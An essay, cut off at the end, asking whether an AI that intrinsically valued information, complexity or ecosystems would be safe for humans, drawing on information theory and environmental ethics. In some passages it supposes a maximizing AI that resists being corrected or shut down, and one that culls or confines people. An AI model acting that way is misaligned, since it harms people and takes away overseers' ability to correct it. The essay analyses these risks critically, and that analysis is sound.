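# Would an AI that intrinsically valued information or complexity be safe for humans?

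## What it means to value information or complexity for its own sake

Most proposed goals for a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) concern people's happiness, wishes or instructions. Some philosophers, computer scientists and company founders hold that information, complexity, knowledge or interestingness is good in itself, wherever it occurs, and a few of them have proposed one of these as a goal for AI. An AI with only such a goal would have reason to preserve humans in so far as they contain or produce what it values. Human brains, languages and cities are full of information, but whether that would keep humans safe depends on exactly what the AI counts as valuable and what else could supply it.

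These proposals come partly from dissatisfaction with happiness as a goal. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye note that anyone who makes human happiness the ultimate good must choose whether to raise the happiness of the unhappiest people, the average, the median, or the sum. They concede that any measurable good, including their own, forces the same choices about distribution. But happiness is also hard to measure, while information can be measured in bits, which are the same in every country.

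The other attraction is neutrality. Moral systems from different cultures often contradict one another, and Vidal and Delahaye want a standard that a human, an organization, a robot or an extraterrestrial could adopt. In *Computation and Civilization*, Charles Bennett (2013) asked a forum of computing specialists a similar question, whether the theory of computation can supply a criterion of value that does not centre on humans. Bennett, a physicist at IBM who devised one of the measures described below, thought such an ethics possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people in practice. This neutrality is also a reason for unease, because a definition of value that favours no culture or species gives humans no special standing.

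### Intrinsic value, and what an agent does about it

A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and that this is good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, the answer eventually has to be that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. People usually value information instrumentally. A storm warning, for example, is good because it saves sailors' lives. Someone who values information intrinsically thinks the warning would be worth something even if there were no sailors to hear it.

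The idea has a precedent in philosophy. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the encyclopedia reproduces, includes truth, knowledge and novelty alongside life, pleasure, friendship and freedom. An agent that valued only knowledge would have no reason to protect friendship and freedom where these did nothing for knowledge, while an agent that valued all of the more than two dozen goods on the list would still have a reason to protect them.

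G. E. Moore, who began the modern discussion of intrinsic value in 1903, suggested testing whether something has it by imagining that thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Moore used the test against the view that pleasure is the only good. That view implies that a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love or beauty, is better than a world that has all of these and slightly less pleasure, which Moore found absurd. One can apply the same test to information by imagining a universe containing only full hard disks. A reader who sees nothing good there probably values information for what it does for somebody, or as one good among several. Mathematics can determine how many bits a string contains, but the claim that more bits are better is a moral one and needs a moral defence.

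Philosophers also disagree about how an agent should treat what has intrinsic value. Ben Bradley argued in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (2006) that two camps use the term to mean different things. Followers of Moore mean something to be maximized, while followers of Kant mean that certain beings deserve respect. Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), describes a view that accommodates both, on which there can be a duty to promote a good and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. On this view it can be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five, and the same kind of duty may apply to destroying knowledge.

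This distinction affects how an AI would treat people. An agent's *objective* is the quantity or goal it acts to increase, and a *maximizer* picks whatever action it expects to raise its objective most, with no other limit. If an old library stands where a larger one would fit, an agent that maximizes books tears it down whenever it expects that to yield the most books. An agent that respects books leaves the library standing. Similarly, if people hold whatever the AI values, a maximizer spares them only until it finds a better use for their space and materials, while a respectful agent spares them even then. An agent that merely *preserves* what it values would not destroy them either, but it might preserve them the way a museum preserves a butterfly under glass.

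### Three measures

"Information" and "complexity" each have several precise definitions, and an AI that maximized one could behave quite differently from one that maximized another.

The oldest of the three measures used here is Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of a source. The engineer Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, studied how to send messages over telegraph and telephone lines, and for that purpose what counts is the range of messages the source might have sent and how likely each one was. If a source emits symbol *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

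H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. Meaning plays no part in the formula. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, spelled out the consequence: a message heavy with meaning and a message of pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information.

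Entropy is a property of a source, not of any single message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate each message is. They quote the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who thought Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel. Kolmogorov's alternative, which Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s, applies to individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the choice of programming language changes the result, but only by a constant that does not grow with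 the string.

Both measures are highest for random objects, so Bennett proposed a third, *logical depth*, which measures the time a computer needs to produce an object from a very short description of it. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett presents it as a measure of the evidence an object carries of a long, eventful history. The shortest program for an object represents its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time represents the number of steps in its most plausible past. A fossil is deep because no short, simple process would plausibly have made it. But Bennett observes in *Complexity in the Universe* that even an old rock may be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate everything that happened to it.

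The exact definition does not rest on the single shortest program. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, gives the depth of a string *x* at significance level *s* as

D*ₛ*(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p\*| < s }.

Here U is a universal computer, *p* is a program that makes it print *x*, T(p) is the running time of *p*, and |p| is its length in bits. The shortest program that prints *p* is *p*\*, so |p| − |p\*| is the number of bits by which one could compress *p*. Depth is the least running time among programs for *x* that contain fewer than *s* bits of redundancy. Equivalently, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less time than *d* is compressible by at least *s* bits. Bennett interprets those bits as ad hoc assumptions, so explaining the object by a quicker origin means assuming at least *s*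 bits of luck.

Bennett's definition of depth counts programs other than the shortest, provided that they are not themselves compressible by *s* bits or more. This matters when the shortest program for a string is slow but one a hundred bits longer is fast. If only the shortest program counted, the string would be deep because of a hundred-bit difference, and a slight change of programming language could make it shallow. Vidal and Delahaye, who measure value by depth in their ethics of organized complexity, state the simpler definition, which counts only the shortest program.

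Bennett also proved a *slow growth law* for depth. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity obeys such a law, since flipping a coin repeatedly can produce any amount of either.

### Three strings, a disk and a genome

Take three strings of a million binary digits each: all zeros, the results of a million fair coin flips, and the first million binary digits of pi.

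| String | Shannon entropy of the source | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | About 20 bits to state the length, plus a short fixed program | Minimal |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Minimal |
| Digits of pi | 0, for a machine that always prints pi | About 20 bits, plus a somewhat longer fixed program | Probably higher than the other two, but unproven |

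The string of zeros is both simple and shallow, because a program that amounts to "print 0 a million times" is tiny and finishes almost at once. The coin flips have no pattern for a program to exploit, so normally one can do no better than copy the whole string into the program. A counting argument in Grünwald and Vitányi shows that fewer than one string in 2*ᵏ* has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a million fair flips is below one in a million. But the copying program runs quickly, so the coin flips are as shallow as the zeros.

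The binary digits of pi score differently on these measures. They look like coin flips, and an observer who only counted ones and zeros would estimate an entropy of about one bit per digit. But a short program generates them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is close to that of a string of zeros. Because that program needs many steps, Vidal and Delahaye say that the first million digits have a large logical depth. Bennett, discussing the second million digits, writes only that they may be deep, because nobody has proved that no short, fast program exists. "Large" is also relative, since an ordinary computer now produces a million digits of pi in about a second, which is far less computation than the history of a living species represents.

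The ranking by Kolmogorov complexity becomes more troubling with physical objects. A terabyte disk filled with random coin flips has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 8 × 10¹² bits. The human genome has roughly three billion letters, each one of four possibilities and so worth two bits, which puts its Kolmogorov complexity at about 6 × 10⁹ bits at most. The disk's complexity is therefore more than a thousand times the genome's. A second person's genome adds much less than the first, because a program can store it as a list of differences from the first. Even the genome's own bits don't measure its organization. Bennett argues that they reflect how much of the sequence the need to survive leaves undetermined, and that a sizable part of them records "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could as well have gone another way.

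Heat is a better source of noise than disks. Bennett estimated in 2013 that each square metre of the Earth sheds about 10³⁰ bits of entropy a year as heat, roughly a billion times the 10²¹ bits that all of humanity recorded digitally in a year. Statistical entropy and average Kolmogorov complexity are nearly equal for any collection of physical states that has a concise description, so this heat scores high on both measures. An AI that maximized raw information in this sense would have little reason to preserve human records and no reason to preserve people.

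Logical depth, by contrast, does not rate heat as complex. Bennett says that if someone sealed the Earth in a reflecting box and let it reach equilibrium, its state would no longer be complex. Living things, books and fossils rank higher. Depth is therefore a far more plausible thing to value, although its definition refers only to computation and doesn't mention life or experience.

However, an AI could not always calculate its score on these measures. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Depth has a related defect, since a shallow object cannot be proved shallow, though a deep one can be proved deep with exponential effort. A working system would need a substitute, such as a file's size after ordinary compression. Grünwald and Vitányi defend such substitutes for practical work, where they perform well on most of the data people care about, but the substitutes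 are less reassuring as an AI's goal. Ordinary compressors find no pattern in the digits of pi and would score them as noise, so an AI pursuing this substitute would maximize something other than what its designers had defined.

### Unforeseen maxima

The disk of noise is an instance of a general problem. A designer chooses an objective U, considers the options that come to mind, and finds that an attractive option X scores highest on U. The designer concludes that an AI maximizing U will do X. But the AI searches a wider range of options, including some X′ that scores higher on U and that the designer would never have wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this problem an "unforeseen maximum" in a piece titled *Unforeseen maximum*. He gives the example of an AI with the goal of producing smiles. Its designer expects it to make people happy, but it can produce many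 more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiling faces.

A designer who gives an AI the goal of maximizing Kolmogorov complexity may picture it building laboratories and libraries, but random noise would score higher. Yudkowsky has used an example from cryptography to make the same objection to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an AI for progress in compressing what it observes.

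Good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence against an unforeseen maximum. A system that cannot yet rearrange much matter may produce the most smiles by pleasing people, and may find X′ only once it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky suggests that designers overlook X′ because people look for options that are normal and that they like, and X′ is usually neither.

The argument holds only if X′ exists, the AI can reach it, and the AI fully maximizes its objective. An AI that has a limited task, or that stops at a good enough result, may never reach X′, though Yudkowsky does not regard either restriction as sufficient alone. The mere possibility of an unforeseen maximum is therefore not enough to reject a proposal. Someone has to work out which attainable state of the world would score highest and check whether it includes people.

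### Safe in what sense?

"Safe for humans" can mean that people survive, that they live well, that they are free, or that they can correct the AI. An AI might provide some of these without the others.

Human survival has to mean that living people survive. An AI that valued only information might store every genome and a scan of every brain, and consider nothing lost when the people died. The number of survivors also matters, because the species could survive as a few thousand humans in a reserve even if nearly everyone now alive died.

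People who survive may still live badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes what is intrinsically good in the moral sense from what is good *for* a particular person, and if complexity is intrinsically good, the two can differ greatly. Wars and bereavements harm people, but they also lead to letters, inventions and novels, which add complexity. A miserable life may be as complex as a happy one, and an AI that valued only complexity would then have no reason to prefer the happy life.

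Humans could be alive and content without being free. Well-fed animals in a good zoo are alive and perhaps content, but they do not decide where to go. An AI that found humans interesting might similarly keep them in comfort and arrange their lives to make them even more interesting.

People can correct the AI if they are able to switch it off or give it a different goal. This ability deserves its own question because people who have it might repair a failure in any of the other respects. It is hard to get from a maximizer, because an AI whose goal is replaced will usually achieve less of what it valued before. A maximizer that foresees the change therefore has a reason to prevent it, whether it values complexity, smiles or anything else, unless its designers have built in something to counteract that reason.

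These questions apply to four very different kinds of proposal. Some are moral theories about ecosystems, information or complexity. Others are formal agents defined by equations. Mathematicians can prove theorems about these agents, though often under assumptions that no real computer meets. A third group consists of trained systems small enough to run, whose behaviour researchers have recorded in games and simulated mazes. The last is a company's plan for its products, and the evidence for it comes partly from its founder's statements.

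Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that any ethical system faces "countless difficulties" between its founding principles and decisions in real life. People who read a moral theory fill that gap with law, habit and affection for others, and most would stop well before a conclusion that required getting rid of other people. A maximizer has only its objective to guide it. A moral theory is not a design for a machine, and the philosopher who proposed it may never have meant anyone to build one from it. If an AI that followed the theory would harm people, that is first a reason not to build the AI, and only then a reason to doubt the theory.

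## The intrinsic value of ecosystems: the land ethic and its critics

The best-developed theory that places value in a complex whole is about ecosystems, and philosophers have argued since the early 1980s over what it would mean for people. Environmental ethicists call such a view *holism* because it gives species and ecosystems a value beyond that of their members. Holists and their critics, thinking about real forests and populations, worked out what can happen to individuals when the whole takes priority, though holists did not propose their view as a goal for AI.

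### Leopold's maxim

In *The Land Ethic*, the American forester and wildlife ecologist Aldo Leopold (1949) reported that appeals to self-interest had done little to make farmers conserve their soil. In 1937 Wisconsin offered farmers free technical help and the loan of machinery if they wrote their own rules for land use, but ten years later no county had written any. Leopold also thought economics could not justify saving most wild species, because he doubted that even 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to the state had any commercial use.

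Leopold's remedy was to extend ethics to land. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave-girls, and nobody thought it a moral question because the girls were property. Leopold thought modern people regard land the same way. His land ethic widens the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals. He called a thing right if it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it does the reverse. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later widened the moral community again to include everything that exists.

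Complexity comes into the theory through Leopold's account of how land works. Energy from the sun passes up a pyramid, from plants through insects, birds and rodents to the large carnivores at the top. Humans share a middle layer with bears, raccoons and squirrels. Evolution has added layers and lengthened the food chains, and Leopold believed that energy could not circulate normally without this complex structure. Damaged land usually recovers, but in a simpler form that supports fewer people, plants and animals.

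The maxim would be hard to turn into an objective for a machine. Leopold gave no measure of integrity, stability or beauty and no rule for cases where they conflict. According to a chapter published by BBVA OpenMind, ecology has no deterministic laws from which such a rule could come. Leopold also wrote "preserve", not "maximize". And Leopold distrusted anyone who claimed to know which members of the community were worthless, writing that conquerors always think they know this and always turn out to be wrong.

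### Value with nobody left to enjoy it

Leopold asserted that land has a value beyond its usefulness but did not argue for it at length. Routley (1973) supplied a thought experiment in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*. The last person to survive the collapse of civilization sets about destroying every living thing within reach, painlessly if possible. The usual liberal principle that people may do as they like if they harm nobody else permits this, because no other human will suffer or miss anything. Routley still expected readers to find it wrong, and concluded that Western ethics had left something out. Lamb, in *The Last Man*, credits Routley with introducing the example to contemporary philosophers, though it had a precedent.

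Like Moore's isolation test, the example removes everyone to whom the valued thing might be useful. Readers who condemn the last person may be reacting to the person's destructive character or to the animals' deaths, rather than to any value in the ecosystem as a whole. Even if the example succeeds, it shows only that nature has some value when no human interest is at stake. It can't show how much that value weighs against a human life, because the story has no other humans in it.

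In *Environmental Ethics* (1988), the American philosopher Holmes Rolston gave a fuller account of where the value lies. He argued that every organism defends its own life as a good and uses other organisms as means, so an ecosystem contains a great deal of both intrinsic and instrumental value. He thought neither term fit the ecosystem itself, which has no feelings or aims but produces creatures that do. He called the worth of this productive process *systemic value*, and held that people have duties to protect the process as well as its products.

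Rolston ranked individual humans above individuals of other species, but that ranking does not come from systemic value. If the evolutionary process is what matters, a species is valuable partly as a product of that process and partly for what it contributes to it, and humans contribute rather poorly. An agent that cared only about systemic value would therefore have reason to protect evolution from people.

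### Callicott's bears and Regan's wildflower

J. Baird Callicott drew the land ethic's consequences for individuals most bluntly in his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation*. He argued that the land ethic and the animal rights movement are different theories that often give opposite advice. Defenders of animals count the suffering of each creature, while Leopold's maxim judges an act by its effect on the community. By that standard, hunting white-tailed deer may be a duty where deer are destroying a forest. Honey bees deserve more consideration than rabbits because they do essential work, although rabbits have richer minds. It would also be wrong to let dairy cows into a shady wood above a trout stream, even though this would be kind to the cows.

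Callicott applied the same reasoning to people. He held that an individual's moral worth depends on its relation to the whole, and that a single deer is worth less as the number of deer rises. Since humans are omnivores like bears, he argued, their population should "perhaps" be about twice that of bears, allowing for the difference in size. The world has something over a million bears, so this ratio would leave two or three million people, fewer than one in a thousand of those alive when he wrote. He described the population at the time, more than four billion, as a disaster for the biotic community that grew worse as people became more prosperous.

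This describes the highest-scoring world more closely than anything in Leopold does. That world would have large wild areas, intact food chains, top predators and a small human population living much as hunter-gatherers once did. Humanity would survive, but the world would include almost none of the people now alive.

The philosopher Tom Regan attacked the land ethic in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He imagined a choice between killing a rare wildflower and killing a human, when humans are plentiful and the flower contributes more to the integrity, stability and beauty of the community. Killing the human would apparently not be wrong under Leopold's maxim. Regan called the view "environmental fascism". In his own theory, individuals have rights that don't depend on how many others of their kind exist. A year later, William Aiken objected that the land ethic would make it our duty to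 eliminate 90 per cent of humanity.

Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, separates two meanings of "fascism". One is an ideology of race, homeland and heroic leadership, which Hassan finds no logical reason to attribute to holists. The other is the view that states should restrict people's fundamental rights so far as exercising them harms the environment. The serious objection to holists uses only the second meaning. *Ecofascism*, an essay on the history of the term, notes that no regime has yet made protecting nature by authoritarian means its major goal.

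Leopold's maxim might not require mass killing, because the wars needed to kill billions of people would also ruin forests and rivers, and a gradual fall in births would reach the same population without war. But this argument relies on the side effects of killing. The maxim contains nothing that counts against killing as such, so the argument would lose its force if an agent could remove people without damaging much else.

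Hassan reports that Eric Katz distinguished two ways of reading Leopold. If an ecosystem resembles a community, its members matter individually as well as together. If it resembles an organism, only the whole matters, and one part may replace another if the whole works equally well. Katz thought Leopold favoured the first reading. On the second, a person would have no more protection than a cell in a body, and an AI would lose nothing it valued by replacing a person with a machine or another animal that could do the same ecological work.

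Hassan adds that people who value nature only for human purposes may also end up supporting severe restrictions. According to United Nations figures that Hassan quotes, holding global warming to 1.5°C would have required emissions cuts of 3.3 per cent a year if countries had started in 2010, and 7.6 per cent a year from 2020. Further delay makes the necessary measures harsher. This is a fair reply to the claim that only holism leads to coercion. But someone who restricts people for the sake of people has a reason to stop when the restrictions do them more harm than good, and a pure holist does not.

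### Are duties to people part of the theory?

Callicott later gave up the harsh conclusions, agreeing in *The land ethic* (an essay that shares its title with Leopold's) that the theory would be "monstrous" if it implied what Regan and Aiken said. Callicott replied that Leopold had never meant to replace older duties, since Leopold described ethics as a series of "accretions", or additions. Just as people who become citizens of a republic still have duties to their parents, people who recognize that they belong to a biotic community still have to respect human rights.

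Since these duties can conflict, Callicott proposed two rules of priority. The first is that duties from older, more intimate communities take precedence over duties from newer, more impersonal ones. The second is that duties from stronger interests take precedence over duties from weaker ones, and this rule can reverse the result of the first. For example, parents should normally put their own children before a neighbour's, but they should not buy luxuries for their own while the neighbour's go hungry.

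Callicott tested the rules on a dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest, where old forests sheltered the endangered spotted owl. The philosopher Gary Varner had argued that Callicott's view would oblige a voter to side with 10,000 loggers whose jobs were at risk, since human communities come first. Callicott replied that the second rule reverses this priority, because the owl faces extinction and the forest faces destruction, while the loggers face the loss of income and a way of life, which they can replace. If the choice were between cutting down millions of ancient trees and killing thousands of loggers, the rules would favor saving the loggers.

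Leopold's text partly supports this reply. He wrote that the earliest ethics governed relations between individuals and that later ones dealt with the individual and society. He also wrote that a land ethic implies respect for fellow-members as well as for the community. But his maxim has no exception for human rights, and Callicott concedes that Leopold no longer mentions fellow-members by the time he states it. In his 1980 essay, Callicott had recommended the land ethic precisely because it settled competing claims by reference to a single good, but his later version has several.

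The older duties therefore have a source other than the value of ecosystems. Callicott bases them on Darwin and Hume's view that morality came from social feelings. Attachments between parents and children spread to clans and tribes, and rules developed that held these groups together. On this account, people have duties to their families and to humanity because of the kind of animal they are and the communities they have lived in. That may be a good theory of human morality, but the special standing it gives humans depends on the history and feelings of whoever is judging.

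The first priority rule fits the story about social feelings fairly well, though it is not always obvious which of two communities is older or more intimate. The second needs a scale for comparing the interests of a mother, a nation, an owl and a forest, and neither Darwin nor Leopold provides one. Callicott calls the threats to the owl and the old forests the environmental equivalents of genocide and holocaust. If they are that grave, it is unclear why the second rule would not favour the forest over a few thousand loggers' lives. The loggers should surely live, but that verdict seems to rest on a prior conviction about human life rather than on the rules.

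Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Y. S. Lo, in *The land ethic and Callicott's ethical system (1980-2001)* (2001), argued that Callicott should either stop claiming to have a single unified moral theory or revise his system further. According to Hassan, holists must either add protections for individuals until their theory is no longer recognizably holistic, or accept that the whole can override important human interests. The first option is reasonable, since a mixed theory may well be true, but then it is the non-holistic part of the theory that protects people.

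### Saving nature before feeding people

In *Feeding people versus saving nature?*, Rolston (1996) defended a more limited priority for nature. He argued that people already put many things ahead of feeding the hungry when they spend money on other worthwhile things, close their borders to the poor, and tolerate an unjust distribution of wealth. He concluded that they cannot consistently say that feeding people always comes before saving wild nature. He added that high birth rates cancel out gains against poverty, and that the wild land people propose to sacrifice is often too poor to produce much food.

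In a passage headed "When Nature Comes First", Rolston gives the example of the black rhinoceros, whose population in Africa fell from 65,000 to 2,500 in twenty years, mainly because poachers killed the animals for their horns. Zimbabwe adopted a policy of shooting poachers on sight and killed more than 150 of them. Rolston concludes that, regrettably, we ought sometimes to save nature even if people go hungry or die as a result.

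The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks. If rich people wrongly buy luxuries while others starve, they could become consistent by giving up the luxuries. It does not follow that the hungry should give up land. Course notes on Rolston's chapter, also titled *Feeding People versus Saving Nature*, object that he assumes there will always be poor people because there always have been. Attfield (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, judged Rolston's case "inconclusive at best", because socially and ecologically sustainable development will seldom conflict with conservation. But Attfield agreed with Rolston that development is wrong where it could never be sustainable.

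In *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics*, Rolston replied to Attfield and to Andrew Brennan, who also thought the trade-offs avoidable. Rolston defended the tiger reserve at Chitwan in Nepal, arguing that conservation there does and should take priority over some of the desires of poor local people for development. This position is easier to accept than letting people starve, and many who reject holism would accept it too. The hard question is how much a government may take from the people who happen to live where the valuable ecosystem is.

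One example is Kenya's treatment of the Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people, mostly herders, who grazed cattle around Lake Bogoria in the Rift Valley. In 1973 the government created a game reserve there and began evicting them. According to the case the community later brought before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, officials promised 400 families fertile land and a share of the tourist revenue. Only 170 families received any money, in 1986, and each got about 3,150 shillings, then worth some £30. In a decision published in 2010, the commission ruled that Kenya had violated the community's rights and that the displacement was out of proportion to any public need the reserve served.

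Kenya's government was not acting on Leopold's maxim, since it wanted tourists as well as wildlife. Evictions for dams and mines have followed a similar course. But the case shows that people can lose their homes when an ecosystem is protected, even if no one intends to harm them, and that promised compensation may not arrive. The Endorois eventually won because a body outside the Kenyan government recognized their rights.

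### Suffering and diversity

An ecosystem can be in excellent condition while most of the animals in it live badly. Callicott recognized this in 1980 and accepted it, writing that pain is "primarily information", a signal of injury or strain. A wolf chasing a caribou may have sore feet, and Callicott saw nothing wrong with that. If nature as a whole is good, Callicott argued, then pain and death are good as well.

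Philosophers who write about wild animal suffering draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Oscar Horta, in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), stressed how many animals die soon after birth. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, yet in a stable population an average pair leaves only two offspring that breed. If even a small share of the young that die can suffer, the total amount of suffering may be enormous.

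It is uncertain whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in wild animals' lives. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that it probably does, based on a model of how pleasure and pain evolve. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model's mathematics and withdrew that conclusion. The objection to holism does not depend on which is greater. Two forests could have the same species, food chains and stability while parasites caused far more pain in one of them, and someone who valued only the ecosystem would have no reason to prefer the other. Human pain would make no difference either, unless it changed how people affected the forest.

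It is also doubtful that diversity is what conservationists actually care about, though many put it at the centre of an ecosystem's value. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, suggested in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986) that the value of species and ecosystems resembles that of works of art. People value a rare painting for its particular history and setting, and a curator who simply collected as many kinds of object as possible would misunderstand the job. Sober also asked why a theory that values natural wholes should deny the same value to artificial ones.

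In *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012), Donald Maier found that arguments for the value of diversity often establish something else, such as the usefulness of a particular species or people's affection for a particular place. If diversity itself were good, parasites and germs would add value just as orchids do, and people could improve a landscape by importing species. New Zealand has roughly two thousand native plant species, and at least as many introduced ones now grow wild there, but few conservationists regard the increase as an improvement.

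For an AI, this gap between diversity and what conservationists love would create unforeseen maxima, outcomes that best satisfy the AI's goal but that its designers did not anticipate. An agent told to maximize the number of species might fill the planet with engineered beetles, each species slightly different from the next. It could keep very few humans, since a small population would still count as one species among millions.

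### An agent with nothing but the land ethic

Suppose an AI's only objective were Leopold's maxim, with some workable measure of integrity, stability and beauty. It might keep a small human population in suitable habitat, as people keep chimpanzees in reserves, and prevent it from growing, farming widely or building cities. The survivors would have no say over their numbers or way of life. They would also find the AI hard to correct, because it would have reason to resist if people who regained control would probably go back to clearing forests.

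Leopold's humility about how ecosystems work would offer humans some protection at first. An AI that did not understand an ecosystem would be wise to keep all its members, including humans. But this reason would weaken as the AI learned which members the ecosystem could do without.

Callicott could call mass killing monstrous because he, like Leopold and Rolston, had other moral commitments to judge the theory by. An AI with only the maxim would have none. Its designers could copy Callicott's repair by adding duties to people and rules that put those duties first. Human safety would then depend on the added duties and on how well the rules were written, and the AI would pursue the ecosystem's value within those limits.

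## Information ethics: Floridi's respect for everything that exists

Leopold extended ethics to soils, waters, plants and animals, but not to the things people make. In *Information ethics*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (1999) proposed a theory that also covers human-made things. In his view, paintings, books, stars, stones, future generations and dead ancestors all have some claim to moral respect, because anything that exists is also a body of information.

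Floridi's first aim was to give computer ethics a foundation. He complained that most philosophers looked down on the subject as a professional code, like an ethics of carpentry. Older theories mostly judge the person who acts, or the act, whereas Floridi starts from whatever the act affects, which philosophers call the *patient*.

One of Floridi's examples is a boy who plays alone in a dump, smashing the windscreens of abandoned cars. Nobody visits the place or will ever want anything in it, and the boy enjoys himself enormously. Most people would still call this vandalism and mildly disapprove. Floridi says they disapprove because the boy shows no respect for the cars, which he destroys for no purpose. The example works like Routley's last person, with scrap metal in place of living things, and critics can give the same reply, that people dislike the boy's character. Floridi answers that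 we expect the game to harm the boy's character only because we already think the game is wrong.

### Information objects

Floridi's 2002 paper *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* takes its definition of an *information object* from object-oriented programming, in which each unit of software combines data with the operations it can perform. An information object likewise combines data, which determine its identity, attributes and current state, with procedures, which determine how it reacts to other objects. A chess pawn, for example, consists of a colour, a position and a few rules for moving and capturing, so a cork can replace a missing wooden piece.

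People fit the definition too. Floridi says that one can describe a woman called Mary as a particular individual, a human being, an animal or a physical body. Each of these is a *level of abstraction*, a choice of which features to take into account. Higher levels include fewer features and cover more things. The informational level is the highest, and it covers everything except what contradicts itself, such as a round square. Floridi calls all these objects, together with their processes and relations, the *infosphere*.

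In Floridi's theory, an archive has moral worth because it exists, whatever its pages are about. He denies in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* that he is defending the moral worth of emails, encyclopedias or Newton's *Principia* as pieces of meaningful content.

### Entropy and the four principles

Biocentrism, the view that all living things have intrinsic value, treats life as good and suffering as bad. Floridi thinks that being is more basic than life and that *entropy* is more basic than suffering. He uses "entropy" to mean any destruction or corruption of information objects. A corrupted object still exists, but it is poorer because it has lost some of its properties.

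Floridi's use of "entropy" differs from both the physicist's and Shannon's. If someone overwrites the only copy of a novel with random digits, the file's Kolmogorov complexity probably goes up, but for Floridi the world has become worse because a poor object has replaced a rich one.

But Floridi's entropy has no unit. When a founder melts down a bronze statue to cast a bell, we have to judge which object was richer to know whether entropy has risen. Floridi gives no formula for this, only a tentative list of 27 properties that make the infosphere flourish, among them stability, accuracy, richness, accessibility and order. Some of these conflict. The list includes both confidentiality and dissemination, so publishing a secret is a loss by one property and a gain by the other. Vidal and Delahaye criticize such notions of information as vague, and the criticism is fair here.

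Four principles state what an agent owes to the infosphere:

1. Do not cause entropy.
2. Prevent entropy.
3. Remove entropy.
4. Promote the flourishing of information objects and of the infosphere as a whole.

The 1999 version of the fourth principle is to increase the quantity, quality and variety of information. Later versions use the words "preserving, cultivating and enriching" instead. An agent deserves more blame for breaking an earlier principle than a later one. An act deserves unqualified praise only if it causes no entropy and also satisfies at least one of the other three principles. Few human acts meet this standard, since even a doctor who cures an infection destroys billions of bacteria. Floridi accepts that most of the acts we call good cause some entropy but leave the infosphere better on balance.

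Floridi offers a utilitarian paraphrase of this view, on which acts are right to the extent that they increase information and decrease entropy. However, he separates his theory from utilitarianism in two ways that matter for human safety. First, he holds that no later benefit can redeem a serious wrong, such as torturing an innocent child, whereas a utilitarian must admit that enough happiness afterwards could change the verdict. Second, he does not require agents to do the best they can, and he counts any act that improves the infosphere as commendable, even if a better one was available. He also doubts that calculation can settle moral problems at all.

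Floridi thinks our first duty is to understand before we act, an attitude he calls stewardship. An agent that followed him would therefore change things carefully rather than act as a maximizer.

### From Mary to everything that exists

Floridi's main argument begins with Immanuel Kant's view that only rational and free beings have dignity and that everything else has only a price. Floridi imagines Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never be able to choose freely. If Kant is right, she seems to have no claim to respect, and surgeons could take her organs without raising any moral question.

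A follower of Kant might reply that Mary could in principle have been free. Floridi asks what "in principle" means. If it means only that her being free involves no contradiction, the same is true of a chicken. If it means that she has an unrealized potential, she has none, because her condition in the example is permanent. If it means that she would have been free had things gone normally, it follows only that she *would have* deserved respect, not that she does.

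Floridi concludes that Mary's claim must rest on something she still has. In programming, an object inherits some attributes from the general classes it belongs to and adds others of its own. Persons inherit the attribute of being a living organism and add freedom. Floridi suggests that we respect Mary as an organism capable of feeling. This is odd, since she is brain-dead, and he soon moves on to more general attributes.

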